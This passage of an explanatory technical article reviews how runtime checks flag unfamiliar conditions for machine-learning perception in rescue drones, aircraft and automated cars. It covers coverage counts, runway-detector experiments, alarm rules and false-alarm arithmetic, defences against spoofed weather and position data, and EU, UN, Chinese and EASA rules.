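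Requiring a minimum number of images per leaf does not solve this, because the tree then merges rare conditions with common ones. A leaf for night flights might hold 500 test images, five of them showing snow. If the detector fails on all five snow images and on ten of the others, the leaf's error rate is 3%. On a snowy night, the wrapper would then return a bound only slightly above 3%, although the detector had failed on every snow image in the leaf.

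Coverage counts are therefore still necessary. A low count means the error rate is unknown, not necessarily high. In well-tested conditions, the measured error rate is a better guide than the count. An alarm for unfamiliar conditions should indicate to the operator that no reliable measurement exists.

*Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023) applies another method, SafeML, to the same collection of German traffic signs. SafeML checks whether operational data differ too much from the training data for a prediction to be trustworthy. Because it relies only on this comparison, it can also reject images that the model would have handled well.

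### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested how well three kinds of check predict the mistakes of a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They first removed the training images outside their ODD, which left 7,868 of 12,212, or 64%. They trained a small YOLO detector on 6,410 of these, showing 22 runways, and used the rest for validation. The three checks were:

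- **Position and attitude.** This check rejects an image if the aircraft is outside a cone-shaped approach path or tilted too far. The limits include a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, 4° to either side and a roll of 10°.
- **Image statistics.** This check applies quantile limits to brightness, saturation, entropy and edges.
- **Model internals.** For correct detections in training, the team recorded the values in the detector's last layer before the output, sorted them into groups and put limits around each group. The check rejects detections with values outside these limits.

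The test set contained 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The team counted the detector as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, drew a false box or placed the box too inaccurately. By this strict standard, it was wrong on 20.2% of the images. Three measures, all shares of the whole test set, describe what each check achieves:

- Safety gain: images that the detector got wrong and the check rejected.
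- Residual hazard: images that the detector got wrong and the check accepted.
- Availability cost: images that the detector got right and the check rejected.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the original error rate of 20.2%. The last column of the table, calculated from the other figures, gives the share of rejected images that the detector had got wrong.

| Checks | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images |
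|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model internals | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| Position + statistics | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
| Position + internals | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| Statistics + internals | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

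The position check and the image-statistics check were hardly better than rejecting images at random, which would give 20% in the last column. The check on the model's internals did much better, with 38%. The position check's results support the objection to shift alarms most clearly. The detector had trained only on images from inside the approach cone, so every position outside it was unfamiliar. Yet the detector was wrong on 22% of images from outside the cone and 20% from inside, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

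Dario and colleagues conclude that the checks complement each other, because the safety gain from combining them is nearly the sum of their separate gains. Rejecting images at random would produce a similar pattern, though. The three checks together rejected 40.8% of the images and gave a safety gain of 9.7%, while rejecting that many at random would have given about 8.2%. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that passed all three checks.

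In a second experiment, the team corrupted the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity, which gave 15 altered versions of the test set. The position check does not use the image, so the team tested only the other two checks. This table shows the results for medium severity, with the uncorrupted images for comparison.

| Images | Detector wrong | Statistics: safety gain | Statistics: availability cost | Internals: safety gain | Internals: availability cost |
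|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 20.2% | 4.1% | 15.0% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| Brightness | 45.1% | 44.6% | 53.7% | 12.8% | 9.0% |
| Defocus blur | 42.1% | 42.1% | 57.9% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| Fog | 26.1% | 19.9% | 58.7% | 5.7% | 8.6% |
| Frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 60.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 3.7% | 14.6% |

The image-statistics check responded to how different the images looked, which was a poor guide to how much the error rate rose. Medium fog raised the error rate only from 20% to 26%, but the check rejected 79% of the foggy images. Frosted blur, which imitates looking through frosted glass, nearly doubled the error rate, yet the check rejected 19% of those images, the same share as for undamaged ones. It rejected every image with defocus blur or noise, including all those that led to errors.

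The check on the model's internals did badly on noisy images. At the highest noise severity, the detector was wrong on 82% of all images but only 36% of those the check rejected, so rejecting images at random would have worked better. One likely reason is that the check examines the values behind each box, so it has nothing to examine when noise makes the detector miss the runway and draw no box.

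Dario and colleagues conclude that these checks reject too many usable images for safety-critical systems. They consider frequent rejections acceptable for corruptions that are rare in practice. Camera faults may be rare enough for this, but fog is common on many rivers.

Both experiments used only synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio, with fog and blur added by software. The dataset had no weather records, so the position check covered only part of the declared ODD. This experiment did not include a coverage count based on real weather, which could do better or worse.

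### Monitors trained on a model's mistakes

A team can also train a monitor directly on the model's successes and failures. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, did this with real driving images from BDD100K, a public dataset. Their monitor learns fuzzy rules, which apply to a degree instead of either applying or not. Each rule has a typical example, such as a clear day on a city street, and a prediction of whether the detector is reliable in similar conditions. The degree to which a rule applies is

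μ = 1 / (1 + d² / σ²)

where d is the distance between the present conditions and the example, and σ measures how widely the rule's training images are spread. At a distance of σ, the rule half applies.

The attributes were weather, type of scene, time of day and five properties of the picture, including brightness and contrast. From 6,127 images, the monitor learned ten rules and rated two of the ten groups of conditions unreliable: clear nights on city streets when the picture was dark and had little contrast, and overcast days on city streets, even though overcast days sound familiar. It rated snowy days on city streets as reliable, although they are supposedly difficult.

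People can read and check these rules, and Salvi and colleagues turned them into a written operational design domain (ODD) that follows the ISO 34503 standard. The monitor was much less successful as a runtime alarm. They compared it with four other monitors on new images from inside the ODD, counting the detector as wrong if it missed an object.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
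|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
| Naive Bayes | 18.5% | 29.0% | 20.8% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Neural network | 3.3% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
| Fuzzy rules | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |

The fuzzy monitor had the lowest safety gain of the five, although according to the abstract it increases safety more than other monitors do. It rarely raised an alarm, which explains its low availability cost. When it did, the detector was wrong 55% of the time, compared with 46% for random alarms, so the monitor's rules may contain some useful information.

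For missed cars that could lead to a collision, the fuzzy monitor's safety gain was zero, while even the random monitor caught a few. The detector missed objects in about 40% of the images within the operational design domain (ODD), so there were plenty of errors to catch. Salvi and colleagues nevertheless argue that little improvement was possible because the ODD already excluded unreliable conditions.

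The table is also inconsistent. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same error rate for every monitor tested on the same images, but the sums range from 40% to 47%, so small differences between the monitors mean little.

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, trained a monitor to recognise how much damage to an image a model can tolerate. The team, from the universities of York and Oxford, started with 4,110 photographs of German speed-limit signs and a classifier that was 98% accurate. They added artificial haze and blur at five levels each, including none, to make 25 versions of the set. For haze, they mixed each pixel x with a haze colour C:

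x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

where ε sets the strength. They then measured the classifier's accuracy on each version and labelled all the images in it accordingly. An accuracy of at least 70% meant normal driving, 40 to 70% meant a lower speed limit, and anything below 40% meant that the car should stop driving itself. Fifteen versions fell into the normal category, seven into the middle one and three into the lowest.

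A neural network trained on these labels classified 92% of the test images correctly, compared with 60% for always choosing "normal". This approach avoids one weakness of a shift score, because mild haze that the classifier can handle is labeled "normal" even if the original photographs contain no haze.

The 92% probably overstates how well the monitor would work on a real road. Vardal and colleagues shuffled the damaged images before splitting them, so different versions of the same photograph could appear in both the training and test sets. The haze and blur were also uniform across each image, unlike real fog or a drop on the lens. The labels describe the classifier's average accuracy at each level of damage, so the 92% does not measure how often the monitor identifies a particular misread sign.

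Like a learned weather tagger, the monitor is also limited by its own training data, which contained only haze and blur.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

A test for harmful shift raises an alarm only when a change pushes the model's errors above a tolerable level. How much shift a model can tolerate has to be measured on that model. *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts* (Sikar and Garcez, 2024) looked for this limit in a driving simulator by making every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount. On a scale from 0 to 255, the steering network could still follow the road after a shift of 40, was at its limit at 80, and no longer steered at 120.

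The experiment also measured how much the brightness histograms of two images overlap, where 1 means complete overlap. When one image in each pair was brightened by 40, the overlap was 0.63 for one pair of road images but 0.37 for another. The same change can therefore produce very different overlaps depending on the scene, which makes it hard to set one safe threshold. The experiment changed only brightness, so its limit does not apply to snow or blur.

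A team that has measured its detector's error rate in each condition can test for harmful shift without knowing the correct answers on a live flight. In an invented example, a drone's detector is wrong on 5% of images in clear weather, 6% in fog and 25% in snow, and the team tolerates an error rate of up to 8%. A flight that is half clear and half foggy has an expected error rate of 5.5%, so the software raises no alarm, even if fog is rare in the training data. If 30% of the images show snow and the rest are clear, the expected rate is 11%, and the software raises an alarm.

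The accuracy of this calculation depends on the measured rates, so the team should also check them against real missions. For example, people could label 100 independent images from recent flights, including any swimmers the detector missed. If the true error rate were 8%, 16 or more errors would occur less than 1% of the time, so finding that many would be strong evidence of a harmful change. This test comes too late to help the flights it examines, but it can show that the detector needs new training data.

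*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) argues for detecting changes in the input before performance drops. For example, a bolt can gradually loosen but still hold until it falls out, so a monitor that tracks only failures would give no warning. Well-designed systems can also hide a problem for a time by compensating for small errors. The paper mentions an earlier robotics test that looks specifically for shifts that harm performance, but notes that such tests usually work on finished batches of data.

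One method trains a network to identify which of two samples is more recent. If nothing has changed, the network will do no better than chance, which is 50%. A long run of correct answers is evidence of a shift, and the software adds up this evidence with a martingale, as in the sequential tests for single images. The alarm threshold limits the probability of a false alarm to 1%.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway and on a real robot in a laboratory for space robotics. In every experiment with a shift, the method raised an alarm before a failure. It was up to eleven times faster than an earlier method. These results support using the method to warn early of changes that gradually become harmful, but it would also react to a gradual change that never affects the model's accuracy.

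The method treats each flight as one observation, so it takes 13 flights to reach the alarm threshold even if the network is right every time. A fleet of aircraft might complete that many in a morning, while a rescue team that flies three missions a month would need more than four months.

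## What the system does after an alarm, and how the check is maintained

The rescue drone can respond to an alarm by handing a decision to its operator, who usually has time to look at the video, but a car at speed has to respond without help. Neither response is useful if most alarms are false or if nobody notices that the check has stopped working.

### The drone's three rules

Abraham and colleagues combine their two estimates of reliability into one true-or-false flag, "loss of reliability". The flag is true if the model's uncertainty exceeds one threshold or if the training data's coverage of the current conditions falls below another. Three rules, AR1 to AR3, then determine the drone's action from the flag and the detector's confidence score.

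| Rule | Confidence score | Loss of reliability | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR1 | At or above the detection threshold | False | Start tracking the figure and notify the operator |
| AR2 | At or above the detection threshold | True | Lower autonomy for the time being and send a high-priority request for permission to track |
| AR3 | Between the alert threshold and the detection threshold | Either | Send a low-priority alert and carry on with the current task |

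In the snow example, the score of 0.43 is above the detection threshold of 0.4. In familiar weather, AR1 would apply and the drone would follow the figure at once. Because the training data contain little snow, the flag is true and AR2 applies instead. The operator can confirm the sighting, reject it and send the drone back to its search, or ask for more images, which makes the drone move to get a better view.

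The rules work less well if the score is 0.38. AR3 does not use the flag, so the operator gets the same low-priority alert in snow as in sunshine. But the difference between 0.38 and 0.43 means little when snow may have distorted both scores. A team could add a rule that gives such alerts high priority while the flag is true.

No rule applies below the alert threshold. If the detector misses a swimmer completely, it draws no box, and the drone flies on without contacting anyone. The coverage check doesn't need a sighting, so the software can warn the operator as soon as the flag becomes true, for example with "Few training images of snow. Please watch the video as far as the bridge." The operator could also have the drone fly lower. At half the height, a swimmer appears twice as wide, but the camera sees a strip half as wide, so searching a broad river takes about twice as long.

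### Separate thresholds for raising and clearing an alarm

When a shift score stays close to its threshold, small fluctuations can switch the alarm on and off every few seconds. Abraham and colleagues add a hysteresis band to their uncertainty estimate to filter out such brief changes. They don't give its settings, but hysteresis usually means a higher threshold for raising an alarm and a lower one for clearing it. Between the two, the alarm keeps its previous state:

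- on, if s ≥ θ_raise
- off, if s ≤ θ_clear
- unchanged, if θ_clear < s < θ_raise

The table compares a single threshold of 0.7 on the shift score s with a band that raises the alarm at 0.7 and clears it at 0.5.

| Shift score | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | Off | On | Off | On | Off | On | Off | Off |
| Hysteresis band | Off | On | On | On | On | On | On | Off |

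The single threshold raises three alarms, while the band raises one. However, the band keeps the alarm on for a while after conditions have improved, so the operator has to answer a few unnecessary questions. If the team sets the lower threshold too low, the alarm may never clear. If the score is normally about 0.52 in clear weather, for example, an alarm that clears at 0.5 could last for the rest of the flight. The team should therefore look at scores from familiar flights before choosing the lower threshold.

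Hysteresis doesn't prevent one bad reading above 0.7 from causing a false alarm, and it can make that alarm last longer. Requiring three high readings in a row would filter out most single errors. At one reading per second, this delays the alarm by two seconds, which hardly matters when snow is setting in but could matter a great deal when a car drives into a cloud of dust.

### When there is no time to ask

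Abraham and colleagues designed their rules for tasks in which a person has time to respond. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) found that most studies of monitors don't investigate what the system should do after a warning. A common idea is to switch to a simpler controller that doesn't use the unreliable vision model, but for many vehicles nobody has found one that can steer safely without learned vision. The usual alternatives are emergency braking, which can be dangerous on a motorway, and handing control to a driver, which is hazardous when there are only seconds to react. The late alerts in the Tesla crashes show how little time a driver may have after a handover.

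Slowing down gives the car more time to react to objects that the detector finds late. At speed v, with a reaction time t and a braking deceleration a, the car needs a distance of

d = v t + v² / (2a)

to stop. Suppose that it can detect pedestrians reliably up to 40 m away in fog, reacts within half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² on a wet road. It can then drive at up to 16 m/s (58 km/h), because it covers 8 m before braking and 32 m while braking. If the reliable range is only 20 m, the limit falls to about 39 km/h.

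This calculation requires a detection range measured in the current conditions, and an alarm for unfamiliar conditions means that no such measurement exists. The developers can set a low default speed for these cases, but no speed is low enough if the detector cannot recognise a person even at close range.

The system can also try to improve the image. Ferreira and colleagues describe methods that remove haze, water drops or noise, and others that switch to a backup sensor or take a sharper image of one area. Gadd describes a network that converts images from any difficult condition into one shared appearance. The converted images don't look natural, but a segmentation model works better on them. A detector trained only on ordinary photographs may also classify the converted images as unfamiliar, so the team has to measure the detector's error rate on them before relying on them.

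Cleaner images don't help when the objects look different. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector trained in summer that encounters people in winter clothes. They also suggest that a model that can't distinguish between "car" and "truck" could report "vehicle" instead. The drone could similarly report "object in the water" and let the operator identify it.

If the same alarm keeps going off, the team can narrow the permitted conditions until it has collected more training data. It might ban automatic tracking in snow but still allow flights on which someone watches the video. The drone is useful as a flying camera even when its detector is unreliable, so a rescue team rarely has to ground it for that reason.

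A drone can stop more easily than a car, but hovering drains its battery. Waiting five minutes for an answer uses a sixth of a 30-minute flight. If a forecast gives enough notice, the safest response may be not to set out, as when Waymo paused its service before storms.

### How many alarms are right

A false-alarm rate that sounds low can produce many alarms if the software checks often. With one check per second and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the expected number of false alarms per hour is

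3,600 × 0.001 = 3.6

Because successive checks use similar data, several false alarms may reach the operator as one. A check on slowly changing weather doesn't need to run every second. If it runs every five minutes with the same false-alarm rate per check, the operator can expect about one false alarm every 83 flying hours.

Even a check that detects most unfamiliar conditions can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm, if such conditions are rare. Suppose that 1% of flights take place in unfamiliar conditions, and that the check raises an alarm on 90% of those flights and on 5% of familiar ones. Over 10,000 flights, the results would be:

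| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar conditions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Familiar conditions | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or 15%, are right. In general, if b is the share of unfamiliar flights, r the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

r b / (r b + f (1 − b))

Detecting every unfamiliar flight would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 17%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 27%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

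The share of alarms that are correct also depends on the season. If 20% of winter flights take place in unfamiliar conditions, the same check is right in 82% of its winter alarms. If a team reports only one figure for the whole year, its operators will have a poor idea of how seriously to take an alarm in January.

An alarm counts as correct whenever the conditions were unfamiliar, even if the detector performed well. At the yearly rate, a team that flies three missions a month would get about five false alarms and one correct one in three years. If the detector performed well on that one unfamiliar flight, the operators would not have seen any alarm that made a difference.

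### Several drones and one operator

Abraham and colleagues expect several drones to search at once and recognise that one operator may be unable to handle all their alerts. They propose adjusting the thresholds to the number of people available and prioritising the alerts. Waiting drones would make their own decisions until the operator can confirm or overrule them. This solves the workload problem by relaxing AR2, since a drone with an unreliable detector would act without permission.

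Queueing theory shows how quickly waiting times can grow. If requests arrive at random and each takes time s to handle on average, with exponentially distributed handling times, the average wait is

W = s ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of the operator's time that the requests take up. With six drones, six requests per drone per hour and one minute per request, ρ is 0.6 and the average wait is 1.5 minutes. With nine drones, ρ is 0.9 and the wait is nine minutes.

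Bad weather breaks the assumption that requests arrive at random. A snow shower can make all nine drones send requests within the same minute, and the last request would wait eight minutes. In a current of 1 m/s, a swimmer drifts 480 m in that time.

The software can shorten the queue by prompting the operator about the weather only once. If the operator confirms that it is snowing along the whole search area, the answer applies to every drone there, and only the sightings need separate decisions. Confidence scores from snow and sunshine aren't comparable, so the software should not rank those sightings by score alone. It should place a possible person in fast water ahead of one standing on the bank.

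While a drone waits for a person to answer, it can do something that is easy to reverse. It might keep the figure in view for two minutes without declaring a victim found, then mark the position and continue its search. This prevents it from losing a swimmer because nobody answered, and limits the search time lost if the figure is a log.

### Missing and outdated sources

Once a weather report passes its age limit, the software can assume the worst weather, keep using the last reported value, or let its estimate become less certain with time.

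Assuming the worst is safe but causes false alarms. If the feed is unavailable on 5% of flights and the software treats every outage as snow, the outages alone would nearly double the false alarms in the example above. Keeping the last value avoids these alarms but may hide a change that happened after the feed stopped. It suits attributes that change slowly, such as the type of riverbank, and short gaps in attributes that change quickly.

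The third method gradually moves the last estimate towards the usual conditions for the season. If p₀ is the probability of snow at the last report and π is its usual share at that time of year, the probability after time t is

p(t) = π + (p₀ − π) e^(−t/τ)

where τ expresses how long the weather tends to last. Suppose that the last report put the probability of snow at 2%, snow falls 20% of the time in January, and τ is 60 minutes. The probability reaches 10% after 35 minutes and 13% after an hour. If the team wants a warning whenever a poorly covered condition is at least 10% likely, the software raises an alarm after 35 minutes unless another source supplies a newer observation.

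An outage can itself be evidence of bad weather, because storms interrupt power and mobile networks. If a storm is 5% likely beforehand, and the feed fails 10% of the time in storms but only 1% of the time otherwise, Bayes' rule gives a probability of

0.10 × 0.05 / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) = 0.34

that there is a storm when the feed fails. Ignoring the missing report would leave the estimate at 5%. The team can find out whether this matters by comparing its outage log with archived weather.

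The operator's screen should show which source is missing. "Snow reported at the airport" and "No weather report for 40 minutes" may both raise the shift score, but only the second message shows the operator that looking out of the window could provide the missing information.

### False weather data and positions

An attacker who can alter the weather feed could report clear skies to suppress an alarm, or report snow to keep the drones on the ground. An encrypted connection protects a report from changes on the way, and a digital signature lets the software verify who issued it. The signature has to cover the time of the observation, because otherwise an attacker could record a genuine report on a sunny day and resend it during a storm.

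Neither measure can detect a false reading at the instrument. If someone warms a weather station's thermometer, the service will sign and send the wrong temperature. Cross-checks can reveal the error if the sources measure independently, as the airport and the drone's own thermometer do. Two weather apps that both use the airport's data count as one source.

A false position can make several attributes wrong at once, because the software uses it to select a weather station, look up the terrain and calculate the height of the sun. An attacker can cause this by transmitting imitation satellite signals, which is called spoofing. Europe's Galileo satellites broadcast data that let a receiver verify the navigation message, but an attacker can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay.

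The drone can also compare its reported position with readings from its other instruments. A jump of 2 km in one second is impossible, so the software can reject it. A gradual error is harder to detect. If the false position drifts by 1 m/s, it is 1.2 km off after 20 minutes, even though no single step looks suspicious. The inertial unit's position estimate would eventually differ from the false one, but its errors also grow with time. Comparing the drone's height above the ground with a terrain map can help in a steep valley. The sun's elevation is no use for this, because moving 20 km changes it by less than 0.2°.

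The error matters more for some attributes than others. A shift of 1.2 km probably doesn't change which airport is nearest, but it may cause the drone to look up the wrong stretch of river and miss the operator's note about ice.

A cautious rule lets any single source raise an alarm but requires two independent sources to clear it. This makes it harder to hide a storm, but it also makes it easier to ground the fleet with a false report of snow. For a rescue team, cancelling a flight can lead to a death, so when only one source raises an alarm, the system should query the operator instead of stopping the mission.

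These defences protect the context data but not the scene in front of the camera. Ferreira and colleagues describe attacks in which someone paints black lines on a road so that a model misclassifies them as lane markings. They recommend monitors designed for such attacks, since the attacks are likely to evade general monitors. A context check would raise no alarm during such an attack, because the weather, light and place it recorded would be correct.

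### Keeping the check up to date

The training profile describes one version of the training data, so it becomes wrong when the team changes the data without recounting. If the team adds 2,000 images of snow but the profile still lists 100, the drone will keep asking for permission in conditions that the new detector may handle well. Failing to update the profile after removing images is more dangerous. If the team removes its 400 fog images because of a licensing problem, the old profile will still show fog as covered.

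A simple safeguard is to give the detector, the profile and the alarm thresholds a common version number, and to have the software report a fault if the numbers don't match. Methods that measure distances between a model's internal features need new reference values after every retraining, even if the images are the same, because the features depend on the weights.

An accurate count of training images can still mislead after retraining. A network that trains further on new images may lose some of what it learned from the old ones, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. If the team continues training only on snow images, the detector may get worse in clear weather even though the profile correctly lists 7,000 clear images. The team therefore has to repeat its tests in every condition, including those for which it added no images.

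Hardware changes can also make the profile outdated. Hodge and colleagues give the examples of a worn camera mounting that lets the camera vibrate more and a mismatch between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If a sensor sends 28 °F, which is −2 °C, and the software reads it as 28 °C, the check will rule out ice on a freezing day.

A check on weather and light won't detect a new camera, so the profile should include the camera model and its main settings as attributes. A new camera will then correctly trigger an alarm, because the training set has no images from it yet. The team can fly the old and new cameras side by side, compare the detector's errors and decide whether to retrain it.

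The tagger can also become less accurate. A supplier may replace a vision-language model that runs on its servers, or the drone may move to a region where the riverbanks look different. To detect a change in the model, the team can tag the same 200 images every month. If the tagger was right on 90% of them before and is now right on 80%, the difference is too large to attribute to chance. A fixed set cannot reveal a change in the landscape, so the team also needs to label some recent images. If accuracy has fallen on either set, the team may need a new confusion matrix.

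Operators may start dismissing alarms without looking after they have seen many false ones. A log of response times can reveal this. If someone approves nearly every request within two seconds, the request no longer serves as a check, however accurate the software is. The team can add occasional exercises with known answers and show operators what each real alarm turned out to be. Removing the cause of frequent false alarms, such as a white shingle bank that the tagger labels as snow, will probably help more than reminders to pay attention.

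A check that raises no alarms may be broken. Before each mission, the software can run the check on a made-up context missing from the training data, such as dense smoke at night, and confirm that an alarm reaches the operator's screen. This tests the connections and thresholds but not the sensors, which need their own tests.

Hodge and colleagues recommend a written update strategy that covers the immediate response to an alert, an assessment of its effects and the steps to correct the problem. For the rescue team, that would mean deciding in advance who may change a threshold and which tests must follow the change.

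Alarms can also show the team which data to collect. According to Ferreira and colleagues, companies commonly store images during operation so that people, other sensors or other models can label them later for retraining. If the team stores only images that triggered an alarm, it won't find the errors that the check missed, so it should also keep a random sample of the other images. It should also reserve some flights for testing instead of training on all of them.

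### What the rules require

The road-vehicle rules focus on the limits that a manufacturer declares. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. It is in force and was last consolidated on 24 March 2026. As adopted in 2022, it requires the driving system to recognise the conditions and boundaries of its operational design domain (ODD), respond when a condition no longer holds, and anticipate leaving the ODD. The conditions include rain, snow, fog, light and time of day. At a boundary, the vehicle must carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as a safe stop.

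The manufacturer sets those boundaries, and the requirement to recognise them does not extend to comparing live conditions with the training data.

Two new United Nations texts cover automated driving systems, but neither was binding by itself in early December 2026. One is a global technical regulation, and China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those that voted to adopt it on 24 June 2026, according to *ADS* (2026), a record of the negotiations from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Each country then has to implement it through its own procedures, as the law firm Sidley (2026) explains. NHTSA (2026) had asked for public comments on the draft to help determine the US position and how the regulation might relate to future domestic rules.

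The other text is UN Regulation No. 185, on vehicle approval. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the new rules to enter into force in about a month, but the United Nations' formal notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives the member countries of the underlying agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect when that period ends in late January 2027.

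UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says that both drafts rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on a safety management system, in-service monitoring and a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. UN News adds that vehicles must store safety-relevant data. Neither account mentions a comparison with training data. A manufacturer could include a training profile in its safety case, but that is different from being required to run a coverage check on the road.

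Officials are still working out how to interpret the texts. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) was a draft for a September meeting, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a first workshop on implementation in October. One proposed change in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would tie each ODD to a single feature of the driving system. A car with separate features for motorways and city streets would then have two ODDs and might need two training profiles.

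China's binding national standard, GB 44721:2026, will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. If that person doesn't respond, the car must carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes to do so. This requirement covers unanswered requests, which the drone's three rules do not.

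Aviation guidance comes closest to calling for a comparison with training data. In its 2024 concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to monitor whether inputs stay within the boundaries for which the model's performance is guaranteed, including boundaries on the inputs' distribution as well as their range. EASA also asks for training data that represent the ODD, so checking inputs against the intended distribution should come close to checking them against the training data. The paper doesn't prescribe a training profile or a coverage count, and it is guidance rather than law.
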